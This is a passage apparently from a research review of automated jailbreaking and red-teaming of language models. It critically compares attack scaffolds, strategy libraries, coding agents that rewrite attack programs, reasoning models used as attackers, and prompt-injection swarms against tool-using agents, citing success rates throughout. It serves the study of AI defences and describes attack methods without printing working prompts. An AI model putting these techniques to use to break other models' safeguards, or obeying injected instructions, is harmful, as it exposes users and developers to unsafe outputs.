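| One prompt | 67.8% | 68.9% | 21.2% |
| Best of 2 | 71.0% | 72.4% | 22.4% |
| Best of 4 | 78.6% | 81.2% | 24.9% |
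| Best of 8 | 79.4% | 82.0% | 26.1% |
| Beam, width 2 | 68.1% | 70.3% | 26.8% |
| Beam, width 4 | 76.4% | 83.6% | 28.0% |
| Beam, width 8 | 81.3% | 84.5% | 33.7% |

Liu and Xiao conclude that beam search is better at finding strategies that reinforce one another, especially against o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. They compare best-of-8 with a beam of width 8, which sounds like an equal contest. But best-of-8 makes eight target calls per round, and the published algorithm for beam search makes

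W + Σ W × (K − c + 1), summed over c from 2 to C

where c is the size of the combinations. Take a pool of 10 strategies, a width of 8 and combinations of up to 3 as illustrative values. The first step tries 8 single strategies. The second adds each of the 9 unused strategies to each of the 8, which makes 72 calls, and the third adds each of the remaining 8, which makes 64. The total is 144 calls, or 18 times as many as best-of-8. Many of the pairs are duplicates, since adding B to A gives the same pair as adding A to B, but merging them would save only 28 calls. Smaller settings don't rescue the comparison either. The pool has to be larger than the beam, so a beam of width 8 that combines any strategies at all needs at least 72 calls.

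A fair test would compare the beam with best-of-144, and Liu and Xiao's figures give a rough estimate of the result. Going from best-of-4 to best-of-8 added 0.8 points on each Llama model and 1.2 on o4-mini. Going from 8 calls to 144 takes slightly more than four further doublings. If each added as much as the doubling from 4 to 8, best-of-144 would score about 83% on the smaller Llama, 85% on the larger and 31% on o4-mini. The beam scored 81.3%, 84.5% and 33.7%. Extrapolating this far is risky because repeated sampling may level off sooner. If the estimate holds, plain sampling would match the beam on Llama, and the beam's small lead on o4-mini could be due to chance with 400 requests.

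The results for narrow beams support the same conclusion. With the same pool and combination size, a beam of width 2 makes 36 calls per round, but on both Llama models it did worse than best-of-2, which makes two. Combining strategies may still help against o4-mini, where even the narrow beam slightly outperformed best-of-8, though it used more than four times as many calls.

### Comparisons that favour simpler attackers

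AutoDAN-Turbo's lead also depends on who ran the baselines. PAIR scored 16.6% on Llama 3 8B in the AutoDAN-Turbo experiments, but Sabbaghi and colleagues got 66% with PAIR on the same model, using Mixtral as the attacker. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) lists PAIR at 75%, ahead of AutoDAN-Turbo's 62%. TAP scored 35.8% on GPT-4 Turbo in the AutoDAN-Turbo experiments and 84% in its original ones, which used different requests and a different judge. These differences between runs of the same method are larger than most of the gains that researchers attribute to scaffolding.

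AutoDAN-Turbo's strategy library also did worse than PAIR on newer targets. Yuan and colleagues reproduce scores that Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained on commercial and large open models. PAIR beat AutoDAN-Turbo on six of the eight models for which both have a score, including GPT-5.1 (72.5% against 15.5%), GPT-5.2 (38.5% against 21.5%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (13% against 1%). AutoDAN-Turbo won only on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from before 2025. One possible explanation is that its library was learned on older models and describes weaknesses that developers have since fixed.

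A faulty set-up could also explain why AutoDAN-Turbo scored only 0.5% on DeepSeek-R1, where PAIR reached 82.5% and a collection of older jailbreak techniques reached 99%. A working attacker should easily score higher than 0.5% on that target. The results are good evidence that a library does not guarantee an advantage over PAIR, but weaker evidence of how large PAIR's advantage is. A careful rerun would need little new code, because General Analysis publishes a toolkit that, according to SourcePulse's *GA by General-Analysis*, can run TAP and variants of AutoDAN on HarmBench.

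### Rewriting the attack program

A library changes which strategies are available to the attacker, but people still write the code that retrieves them, turns them into prompts and determines when to try again. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, Microsoft, 2026) gave that code to a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs programs by itself. The agent, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6, could edit one file, which contained the whole attack program. The initial version had nine techniques written by people.

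Work proceeds in cycles. The agent reads the results of the last cycle, writes down a guess about why the program did better or worse, and edits the file to test the guess. A separate program that the agent cannot change then runs the new version for five minutes. Three judge models from different companies vote on each reply. If the overall score has risen, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it restores the previous version. Either way it adds what it learned to a file of notes. The overall score is

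S = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + categories covered + targets covered)

so the agent gets some credit for variety, but most of it for success. The agent also sees which techniques worked on which targets and why the judges voted as they did.

Gautam and colleagues had to revise the judges' scoring rules before the judges could guide this search. They first used StrongREJECT's rules and compared the judges' votes with 1,100 human labels. On average, people agreed with only 66.5% of the judges' jailbreak verdicts, because the judges tended to mistake discussion of a harmful topic for help with it. New rules based on whether the reply would enable harm raised this figure to 91.3%.

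To test whether writing code helped more than collecting strategies, the team ran three agents for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1, all starting from the same program. The first could only tune numbers, such as how often to use each technique. The second could also add strategies, written as templates for the attacker, but could not change the surrounding code. The team used this agent to represent systems such as AutoDAN-Turbo and AutoRedTeamer, which also collect strategies in words and leave the code that applies them fixed. The third could change anything in the program.

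| What the agent could change | Highest ASR in any cycle | Mean ASR, cycles 18–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 55% | 46% |
| Numbers and strategy templates | 83% | 64% |
| Anything in the program | 85% | 79% |

Gautam and colleagues emphasise the average in the right-hand column, where freedom to rewrite the program adds 15 points. It adds two points to the best version, shown in the middle column. Both columns describe the same runs, and which one matters depends on the purpose. A tester who wants one strong attack can keep the best version, where almost all of the improvement came from adding strategies. A tester who wants a steady supply of attacks cares more about the average, which also counts edits that turned out badly. The figures come from one target, and a coding agent's results can vary considerably between runs by chance.

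The edits suggest where the extra points came from. The library agent added seven strategies, but its largest single improvement came from rewriting the general instructions with guidance about the target. The unrestricted agent wrote eight functions that build prompts by combining two or more of the original techniques, and most of them present the request as institutional paperwork. It also made the program choose techniques according to the category of harm, which a library with fixed code could not do. The agent makes this strategy choice once, in code, so the attacker doesn't have to reason about it during the attack.

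AutoRISE's best-known figure, an average gain of 17 points over the strongest baseline, comes from comparing collections of prompts. AutoRISE evolved a program against four models, kept 200 of its successful prompts and sent them to five other models. These prompts succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 23.0% for JBDistill-Bench, the best of eight existing collections. No attacker adapted to the new targets. AutoDAN-Turbo, which scored 13.6%, was therefore tested using its old prompts, without the step that retrieves strategies based on the target's reply.

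AutoRISE's lead falls from 17 points to 8.5 without GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller relative of a model used in development. On that model, AutoRISE's prompts succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 37% for JBDistill-Bench's. On Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5, AutoRISE's prompts did worse than the best existing collection, and on GPT-5.2 they succeeded 3% of the time. The same three judges also selected the 200 prompts, so prompts that drew replies the judges tend to overrate were more likely to be selected, and the same error could then raise the final score.

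A second run, against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, is more informative about strategy choice. In the first run the agent had little need to invent anything, and 90% of the successful attacks used three of the original nine techniques. Against the stronger models those techniques stalled at 1–2%. The agent then wrote code for two others, one based on ciphers and one on long series of examples, and these produced 97% of the successes. Researchers already knew both kinds of attack, and the agent's standing instructions listed techniques and gave some hints about frontier models, but the agent worked out which techniques to build and which target to use each on.

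The resulting 200 prompts succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini. None of the older collections exceeded 1.4% on GPT-5.4 or 11% on o4-mini. Every new prompt had worked at least once during the search, so the low rates on retesting also show how much a search's success can depend on lucky replies. The two runs together cost $116, more than half of it for the judges.

### Where the strategies come from

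AgenticRed goes further than AutoRISE by having a model design complete attack systems. In each generation, GPT-5 writes several candidates, and the program tests them on a small set of requests and adds the best one to an archive that GPT-5 draws on for the next generation. The researchers started the archive with two designs. The better one adapts Adversarial Reasoning to use the judge's confidence instead of the target's output probabilities. Within six generations, AgenticRed produced a system that succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests against Llama 2 7B, compared with 60% for the original Adversarial Reasoning.

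When Yuan and colleagues removed the better starting design, progress stopped after the second generation. The model was much better at improving a good human design than at finding a good design itself. It also kept returning to the same ideas. In all ten generations of the search against Llama 2 7B, the winning system used attack templates and recombined earlier prompts, and in eight it also included code to suppress refusals. Yuan and colleagues attribute this repetition to training on the published red-teaming literature. If they are right, a model that is free to choose its strategies will mostly select, skillfully, from those researchers have already published.

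Choosing well among known weaknesses can still be useful when tests are expensive. *CART*, by Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), picks a risk category and a strategy before each test. It covers every category first, then divides the remaining budget using Thompson sampling. This method keeps a probability distribution for how promising each category is, draws a random value from each distribution and tests the category with the highest draw. Categories that have produced failures come up more often, but the program still returns to those it has tested less. CART found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts on every target where this baseline was available, including agents that use tools.

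CART returns to categories where it has already found failures, so one would expect it to find more of them. The team warns against reading the higher count as an estimate of how often a model fails in use. CART also rewrites its prompts as it goes, which the baseline does not do. Comparing CART with a version that picks categories at random but rewrites prompts the same way would show whether its choice of categories helps.

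## Reasoning models without a scaffold

Strategy libraries, search trees and attack programs do part of the planning outside the model that writes the attacks. A reasoning model learns to plan in training, so it may gain little from code that plans for it. If so, scaffolds mainly made up for the weakness of attacker models from 2023 and 2024, and a developer could now instruct a good reasoning model to attack without building a scaffold.

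The main evidence for this view is *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, a *Nature Communications* study by Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026). They argue that a reasoning model can plan its attack in a scratchpad hidden from the target, so it does not need the complex prompts, fine-tuning and conversation control of earlier research.

### One prompt and ten turns

The attackers were four reasoning models from 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each attacked nine targets, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 70 harmful requests covering seven areas such as cybercrime and weapons. The attacker's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation, contained the request and guidance on how to attack. A program opened with a greeting, then passed messages between the attacker and the target for ten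 turns.

The target saw the whole conversation, unlike in PAIR, so the attacker could start with harmless messages and escalate. No program scored the replies during the attack, kept the best candidates or restarted failed conversations. Each attacker had one conversation with each target about each request, which produced 25,200 replies.

Three judge models then rated every reply from 0 to 5. A 5 required detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, which is a stricter standard than HarmBench's. The three researchers also scored 100 replies, and their average scores closely matched the judges' (an intraclass correlation of 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the judges agreed only moderately with one another on exact scores, and the main results depend on whether a reply got a 5.

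### What the 97.14% counts

The study's best-known figure is an overall success rate of 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counts as broken if any of the 36 attacker–target pairs produced a top-scoring reply in any of its ten turns, so each request had 360 chances to be broken. If each pair independently had a 10% chance of breaking a given request, about 98% of requests would still count as broken.

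The results for individual models vary much more. In this table, an attacker gets credit for a request if it succeeded against any of the nine targets, and a target counts as broken if any of the four attackers succeeded. The study gives the percentages, which correspond to these numbers of requests:

| Model | Role | Requests broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 63 of 70 | 90% |
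| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 61 | 87.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 50 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 9 | 12.86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 63 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Target | 50 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | Target | 50 | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 43 | 61.43% |
| o4-mini | Target | 24 | 34.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target | 23 | 32.86% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 2 | 2.86% |

Even these figures overstate what one attacker achieves against one target. All four attackers together broke only two requests on Claude 4 Sonnet, so none of them can have exceeded 2.86% against that model. In a preprint of the study, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave 95% confidence intervals of 81–95% for DeepSeek-R1 and 77–93% for Grok 3 Mini, so the order of the top two attackers could be due to chance. Qwen3's interval, 7–23%, is far below the others.

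Hagendorff and colleagues define the 97.14% clearly and decline to compare it with success rates from other studies. Others who repeat the number tend to leave out the definition. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), a survey, gives it as an "overall success rate" without explaining what it counts.

### The same prompt without a reasoning model

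The team ran two controls to find out what caused the jailbreaks. In one, they sent each request directly to the targets. Mean harm scores stayed below 0.6 on every target. Even DeepSeek-V3, which had the most top-scoring replies, gave them to only three of the 70 requests. This confirms that the targets normally resist these requests. But the control has no attacker, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of a long conversation. The preprint included only this control, though it already concluded that scaffolding was no longer necessary.

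The published study added a more useful comparison. Hagendorff and colleagues gave the attacker's role and the same system prompt to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. They chose it because its weak safety training makes it less likely to refuse the job. They used a random subset of requests and collected 900 replies, which works out to ten requests with nine targets and ten turns each. Only four replies got the top score, and the mean was 0.885, compared with 1.845 for DeepSeek-R1 on the full set. They concluded that advanced reasoning is essential for high success rates.

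V3's figure of 4 in 900 counts replies, while R1's 90% counts requests, so the two can't be compared directly. V3's four top-scoring replies could have come from one to four requests, which puts V3 between 10% and 40% on the measure that gives R1 90%. As a share of replies, V3's rate was 0.4%. The combined rate for the four reasoning models ranged from 2.3% of replies on drugs to 7.9% on cybercrime, so their overall rate was roughly 5 to 18 times V3's.

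That is still a large difference, and V3 is a sensible control because DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model. But R1's later training changed more than whether it reasons before answering. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, and a less safe model may be a more willing attacker. Willingness can matter because, according to *ATTCK-R* (2026), most instruction-tuned models refuse to write adversarial prompts even when the instructions describe the task as red-teaming. *ATTCK-R* leaves to future work the question of how much such refusals lower an attacker's success rate. The small number of requests also weakens the control, because the rate of top scores varied more than threefold between categories.

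Even a perfect comparison of V3 with R1 would show only that one non-reasoning model attacked poorly with one prompt, not that reasoning is essential. Reasoning isn't sufficient either, since Qwen3 235B had the same prompt and a chain of thought, yet its mean harm score was 0.55, below V3's 0.885. The best and worst reasoning attackers differed by 1.64 points, more than the 0.96 points between R1 and V3.

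### What the prompt supplied

The set-up was simple but included some scaffolding. The system prompt explained how to conduct an attack over several turns, gave advice on handling refusals and suggested persuasive strategies. The team had improved the prompt through extensive pretesting. When they reduced it to a brief order to jailbreak the target, the reasoning attacker no longer seemed able to succeed.

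That last result is an ablation of the written instructions, and it suggests that they were as necessary to the attack as the reasoning model was. Most of PAIR's measurable benefit also came from human-written examples.

The attackers also mostly kept to the strategies the prompt suggested. Hagendorff and colleagues distinguish their method from GOAT, an earlier conversational attacker whose instructions set out its strategies in advance, but the two seem to differ only in degree. Their results support a narrower claim, that a reasoning model with good written instructions can succeed without search code, a stored library or a judge to guide it. The results don't show whether it would do better with them, because the team didn't run the same models inside a larger scaffold. The team describes its contribution as conceptual rather than comparative.

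The team cancelled R1's advantage by appending a short, fixed instruction to every message the target received. The instruction was to refuse firmly if the conversation had asked for or encouraged anything harmful. On ten requests, R1 then got five top scores in 900 replies and a mean score of 0.855, which is about as well as V3 had done against targets without the instruction. The team did not establish how much the instruction would reduce the targets' helpfulness on ordinary requests.

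### When planning spoils the attack

Qwen3 235B failed largely because it often told the target which questions it was going to ask or explained its strategy, although its system prompt contained instructions not to. It also confused its role and began trying to prevent a jailbreak, which moved the conversation to safe topics. Targets refused in about 32% of their replies to Qwen3, compared with 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

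Some of the more successful attackers instead failed to press further after a jailbreak worked. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognized the success and refused to go on, citing ethical or safety concerns, and at other times merely summarized what the target had written. Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and stopped asking. Stopping early doesn't affect the share of requests broken, since one top-scoring reply is enough, but it limits what a red team can learn about how much a target will reveal. Grok 3 Mini kept pressing for more detail, and it had the highest mean harm score (2.19) even though R1 broke two more requests.

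Reasoning may not have caused these failures. A model with no chain of thought might also disclose its strategy if it follows instructions badly, and R1's withdrawal may be due more to its safety training. But an attacker that writes out its plans can leak them. A program could prevent much of this leakage by passing on only the text that the attacker marks as its message, so a small amount of scaffolding would help a reasoning model here.

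### Reasoning models inside a scaffold

Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, put reasoning and non-reasoning models into the same scaffold. Commercial models usually refuse to attack other models, so an experienced human red-teamer first wrote a conversation that persuades a model to take part. The team placed this conversation, with some general guidance on jailbreaking, at the start of every attacker's context. The attacker then worked in cycles:

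1. It receives a request and a strategy, and writes a plan.
2. It talks to the target for a fixed number of turns, with instructions to keep its planning out of the messages.
3. A GPT-4o judge decides whether the attack worked and gives a reason. The attacker then writes down how it could improve.

Failed cycles stay in the attacker's context, so it can learn from them. It gets up to ten cycles with a strategy of its own choice, and then up to ten with each of eight strategies written by human red-teamers. The process ends when a separate judge built on o3 confirms a success. In early trials the attackers judged their own success, but they reported too many false successes.

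The reasoning attackers were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and the non-reasoning attackers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. On HarmBench's 200 standard requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an attack success rate of 97.5% against GPT-4o. Against the more robust Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3 had the highest rate, 60.5%. The reasoning models also improved faster from one cycle to the next.

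These results support the view that reasoning models make better attackers, but not that they can do without a scaffold. No attacker, reasoning or not, produced a useful attack in the first cycle, before it had any experience of the target. That cycle (six turns for Claude models and three for Gemini models) was shorter than a conversation in the Hagendorff study, which may partly explain why one conversation was enough in that study but not in this one.

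The human strategies also turned non-reasoning models into strong attackers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning is essential. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strategies clearly helped every attacker, including the reasoning models. Some of that gain may come from extra attempts, because an attacker received the human strategies only after failing with its own, and then had up to 80 more cycles. At six turns per cycle, an attacker could send the target up to 540 messages per request over the whole procedure.

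Another weakness of the comparison between the two groups is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro belong to later generations than the non-reasoning models from the same companies. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that more capable models are generally better attackers. GPT-4.1 and o3 are a closer match, with versions dated two days apart in April 2025, but their training still differed. The scaffold also had every attacker write a plan before each conversation, so the non-reasoning models had a chain of thought too.

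The main comparison excluded DeepSeek-R1 because it refused the task. Its chain of thought showed that it had misread the instructions as a request to produce the harmful content itself. Kritz and colleagues suspected that it needed a different opening conversation. The Hagendorff study supports this, since R1 got target models to comply with more harmful requests there than any other attacker did.

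### The same attacker with thinking on and off

A clean test would run the same reasoning model as the attacker with thinking on and then off, keeping the prompt and the number of target calls the same. No study published by late 2026 appears to have done this. The test could use Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3 235B, which all let users switch thinking off and served as attackers in the experiments described above.

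Researchers have more often varied the target's reasoning, with mixed results. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested a trained prompt-injection attacker against GPT-5.6-Terra at several levels of reasoning effort. On one benchmark, raising the effort from low to high reduced the attacker's success rate within ten attempts from 48.4% to 43.6%. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), by contrast, turning on thinking in Qwen-Flash raised the success rate of a simple injection on banking tasks from 33% to 66%. The paper's explanation is that the model got better at carrying out the injected task but no better at recognizing it as an attack.

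In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026), the target explains within its own session why an attack failed, and a separate attacker writes the next attempt. Removing the reasoning from this criticism cut later attack success by 6–17%. Reasoning about a failure can therefore help, at least when the model doing it has access to the target's context and reasoning, whereas an ordinary attacker has only the target's reply.

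Two studies varied written thinking in the attacker, but neither started with a reasoning model. In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) prompted Qwen2.5 7B to analyse the request and devise a strategy before writing each attack. This did not improve its success rate. They then fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 examples it had generated beforehand. For each one, they gave it an existing jailbreak prompt, and it wrote reasoning that could lead to such an attack, followed by its own version. After fine-tuning, reasoning before each attack clearly helped. The attacker never sees the target's replies, so the experiment tests planning but not reflection.

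Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model to play both attacker and defender, with a private chain of thought in each role. A version trained without the chain of thought produced the least varied attacks of the methods they compared. More varied attacks are not necessarily more successful, though, and the defenders' results give no clear sign that the chain of thought made the attacks stronger. On Qwen2.5 14B, the defender trained with a chain of thought gave harmful replies to 4.6% of adversarial HarmBench prompts, against 3.1% for the one trained without. On a set of older role-play jailbreaks, the rates were 4.0% with a chain of thought and 8.2% without. Because the version without a chain of thought lacked it in both roles, even a clear difference would have been hard to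 attribute to the attacks.

The closest thing to a test on a reasoning model comes from outside red-teaming. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), GPT-5-mini played the impostor in a game where one player must eliminate the others without being found out. Raising its reasoning effort cut its win rate from 58% to 21% over 24 matches. Its plans showed that it lost more often because it kept putting off attacks to wait for a moment with no witnesses, which gave the other players time to finish their missions. This was an exploratory result for one model in one game, but a red-teaming attacker with only ten turns could also lose by waiting.

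## General capability and the capability gap

In most comparisons of reasoning and non-reasoning attackers, the reasoning models are also newer. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so their success may owe little to their chain of thought or scaffold. Some researchers think that an attacker's general ability, relative to the target's, matters more than the procedure it follows. If they are right, a developer should spend money on a stronger attacker model before spending it on planning code.

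The main evidence comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, by Alexander Panfilov and three colleagues. They first released it in May 2025 under the bolder title *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*.

### More than 600 pairs of models

Panfilov and colleagues set 22 attackers against 29 targets, for more than 600 pairs. They tested the first 50 behaviours in HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts at each. They used four published methods: PAIR, TAP, PAP's persuasion techniques and Crescendo, which escalates over a conversation.

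The attackers' refusals were removed first. Otherwise, the results would partly have measured willingness to attack, which can outweigh ability, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 in Kritz and colleagues' experiments.

The paper measures general ability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from physics to psychology. Attack success rose almost linearly with the attacker's score. The paper reports a rank correlation above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another, where 1 would mean that attackers rank in the same order on both measures. Both figures are high for a benchmark that doesn't test jailbreaking.

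Allowing 25 attempts makes the differences in skill look larger than they are. If attempts are independent and all behaviours are equally hard, an ASR@25 of 31% requires success on 1.5% of attempts, and 69% requires 4.6%. The low end of the scale is also the least reliable, because the judge's false positives accumulate over the 25 attempts. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of replies as successes, an attacker that never succeeded would still score 22%.

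### The formula and a doubtful minus sign

The capability gap is a difference in log-odds. A benchmark score p becomes logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

Log-odds magnify differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 52% adds 0.08, while going from 96% to 98% adds 0.71, because it halves the errors. This is reasonable as long as the errors reflect ability, but near 100% some of them reflect faulty questions, so the gap between two very strong models can depend on a small share of doubtful answers.

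The main text gives a median line across targets with a slope of 1.73 and an intercept of −0.79:

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Each additional unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by e^1.73, or about 5.6. An attacker that scores 0.62 and a target that scores 0.80 have log-odds of 0.49 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.90. The formula gives a logit of about −2.3, which corresponds to an attack success rate of 9%. If the scores are equal, the gap is zero and the predicted rate is 31%.

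These predictions are probably too low. In the appendix, Panfilov and colleagues fit the same kind of line to each target separately, and the intercept is positive for 19 of the 23 targets that they don't treat as outliers. With only 29 targets in total, 19 positive intercepts are a majority, so the median can't be −0.79. The likeliest explanation is a slip in the sign, and it makes a large difference:

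| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | ASR with −0.79 | ASR with +0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.62 | +0.90 | 68% | 91% |
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.62 | 0.80 | −0.90 | 9% | 32% |

With the sign as printed, an attacker needs a score of about 0.86 to succeed half the time against a target that scores 0.80. With the sign reversed, it needs only 0.72. The slope is the same in both cases, so the evidence still supports the claim that better attackers succeed more often, but the claim that attacks mostly fail once the target is the stronger model is less certain.

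The separate fits also can't show that success depends on the capability gap rather than on the attacker's capability alone. Each target's score is constant within its own fit, so subtracting it from every attacker's score changes only the intercept. A steep slope for every target would show that more capable attackers succeed more often. Showing that the target's capability also matters would require finding that targets at the same gap are about equally easy to break.

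Early Llama models don't fit that pattern. In tests by Sabbaghi and colleagues, PAIR also broke the more capable Llama 3 8B about twice as often as Llama 2 7B. Howe, Mckenzie and Hollinsworth (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, likewise found that larger models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. An exam score is a crude measure of a model's defences because it leaves out how hard the developer worked on safety.

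### Method, judge and subject

The choice of method still mattered in the Panfilov study. At equal numbers of queries, TAP and PAIR beat Crescendo and PAP. A more capable attacker model raises the success rate, and a better method raises it further at the same capability gap.

The slope also gives a rough way to compare tree search with attacker capability. In the ten-query comparison by Tan and colleagues, TAP's lead over PAIR on open models (72.6% against 58.8%) is a difference of 0.62 in log-odds. Dividing by the slope, 1.73, gives 0.36, which is about the log-odds difference between MMLU-Pro scores of 0.62 and 0.70. The conversion combines two studies with different budgets, so the figure is only approximate, but it suggests that tree search helps about as much as a modest model upgrade.

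Panfilov and colleagues also varied the judge that rates attempts during the attack. A better judge picked out the best attempt more reliably, but the attempts themselves didn't improve. TAP's collapse with a weak evaluator is consistent with this. The result is also evidence against the value of reflection, at least for these attackers. If the scores helped them much, more accurate scores should have led to better prompts. A red team that saves every attempt and grades them all afterwards could probably use a weaker judge during the attack, provided the judge can't end the run.

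Attack success correlated more strongly with attackers' scores on social-science questions than with their scores on science and engineering questions. Panfilov and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion matters, and they want developers to measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are. Social skill probably plays some part in jailbreaking, but this evidence for it is thin. Multiple-choice psychology questions test knowledge of persuasion rather than skill at it. Models that score higher in one subject also tend to score higher in others, which makes the subjects' effects hard to separate with only 22 attackers.

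The same difficulty affects the whole study because it reports correlations. More capable models are usually also newer and larger. Newer models may have been trained on more of the published jailbreak literature, and they are better at following the strict output formats that methods like PAIR require. Any of these differences could explain why attack success rises with capability.

Two smaller studies suggest the same. *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek) simulated over 6,000 conversations between models of 0.6 to 120 billion parameters and found that harm tended to rise with the attacker's size relative to the target's. Size is a less reliable measure of capability than a benchmark score, since a recent small model can outperform an old large one. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026), which tests a method that hides a request among other tasks, shows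 that easy targets can mask differences between attackers. Using a larger model to write the attacks added only one percentage point on two small Qwen models that were already easy to break, but 16 points on a harder one.

### The test repeated with 2026 models

None of the attackers in the Panfilov study was a reasoning model. The closest thing to a replication with reasoning models is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which tested prompt injection with attackers that all reasoned at a high setting.

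In each of the 100 scenarios, an AI agent uses tools to carry out a user's request, and the attacker can plant text in the result of the last tool call. The attack succeeds if the agent's next step is a specified tool call unrelated to the request. These specified calls are chosen at random and are mostly harmless, so the test measures whether the agent follows planted instructions, not whether it recognises danger. A program checks whether the agent's call and its arguments match the specified ones, which avoids the errors of a judge model.

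Every attacker worked inside the same large scaffold. Eight teams of two agents attacked in parallel, and each agent could call the target 20 times, for 320 calls in total. The agents saw their scores, shared notes, and could look up the best attempts so far. Each team started with a strategy from a library. The Gemini targets ran without the external filters that normally protect them.

Kurakin and colleagues report the share of scenarios in which the target held out. Turned round into attack success rates, with the first 150 target calls counted, the results are:

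| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |
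| Mean | 57.9% | 57.9% | 61.3% | 76.9% |

Argon is the best attacker on every target, by a wide margin on the two newer Flash models. The three Flash attackers are much harder to rank because, with 100 scenarios per pair, differences of a few points could be chance. On average, 3.7 Flash did no better than 3.6 Flash. The table supports the view that capability matters, but most of that support comes from Argon rather than from a steady climb like the one on MMLU-Pro.

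The table offers less support for the capability gap as a predictor. A model that attacks itself has a gap of zero on any benchmark, so a single curve relating gap to success would give every such pair the same success rate. The rates are 83%, 18%, 27% and 13%. Most of that spread comes from the targets. The 3.6 Flash attacker succeeded 83% of the time against its own model and 21% against 3.7 Flash, one version later. The three open-weight targets do well on standard capability benchmarks, but every attacker broke them in at least 91% of scenarios. Attacker ability predicts success reasonably well here, but the target's general ability does little to predict how well it resists attack.

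A model can therefore become less secure after its release without changing, as stronger attackers appear. Attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 27% of scenarios when the attacker was the same model and in 66% when it was Argon. A developer who tests a model only against attackers of the same generation will underestimate what the next generation can do to it.

The 150-call budget partly explains why weaker attackers had a 0% success rate against Argon, so the result doesn't prove that Argon is immune to these attackers. When Argon attacked itself, its success rate rose from 13% at 150 calls to 34% at 320.

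Kurakin and colleagues also compared five attackers by their scores on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting software flaws. The models' ranking on ExploitBench almost matched their ranking as attackers against Gemini 3.6 Flash. Argon led both, with 87.4% on ExploitBench and 97% on the attack, and Gemini 3.8 Flash came last in both, with 22.3% and 83%. Only GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 switched places between the two rankings. Five models are too few to tell whether skill in cybersecurity matters separately from general ability. These scores also don't contradict the social-science result, because persuading a model to answer a harmful question may take different skills from slipping an instruction into its data.

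Judging from the logs, Argon was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary part of the user's task, and at avoiding suspicious wording. Its agents also checked the shared list of best attempts more often and converged sooner on strategies that were working, so part of the stronger model's advantage came from using the scaffold better.

### How far a scaffold can close the gap

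The same study includes one of the few direct comparisons between upgrading the attacker and upgrading its scaffold. Kurakin and colleagues varied the strategy library for two attackers targeting Gemini 3.8 Flash, again with 150 calls per scenario.

| Attacker | No library | Ready-made library | Library built during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% |

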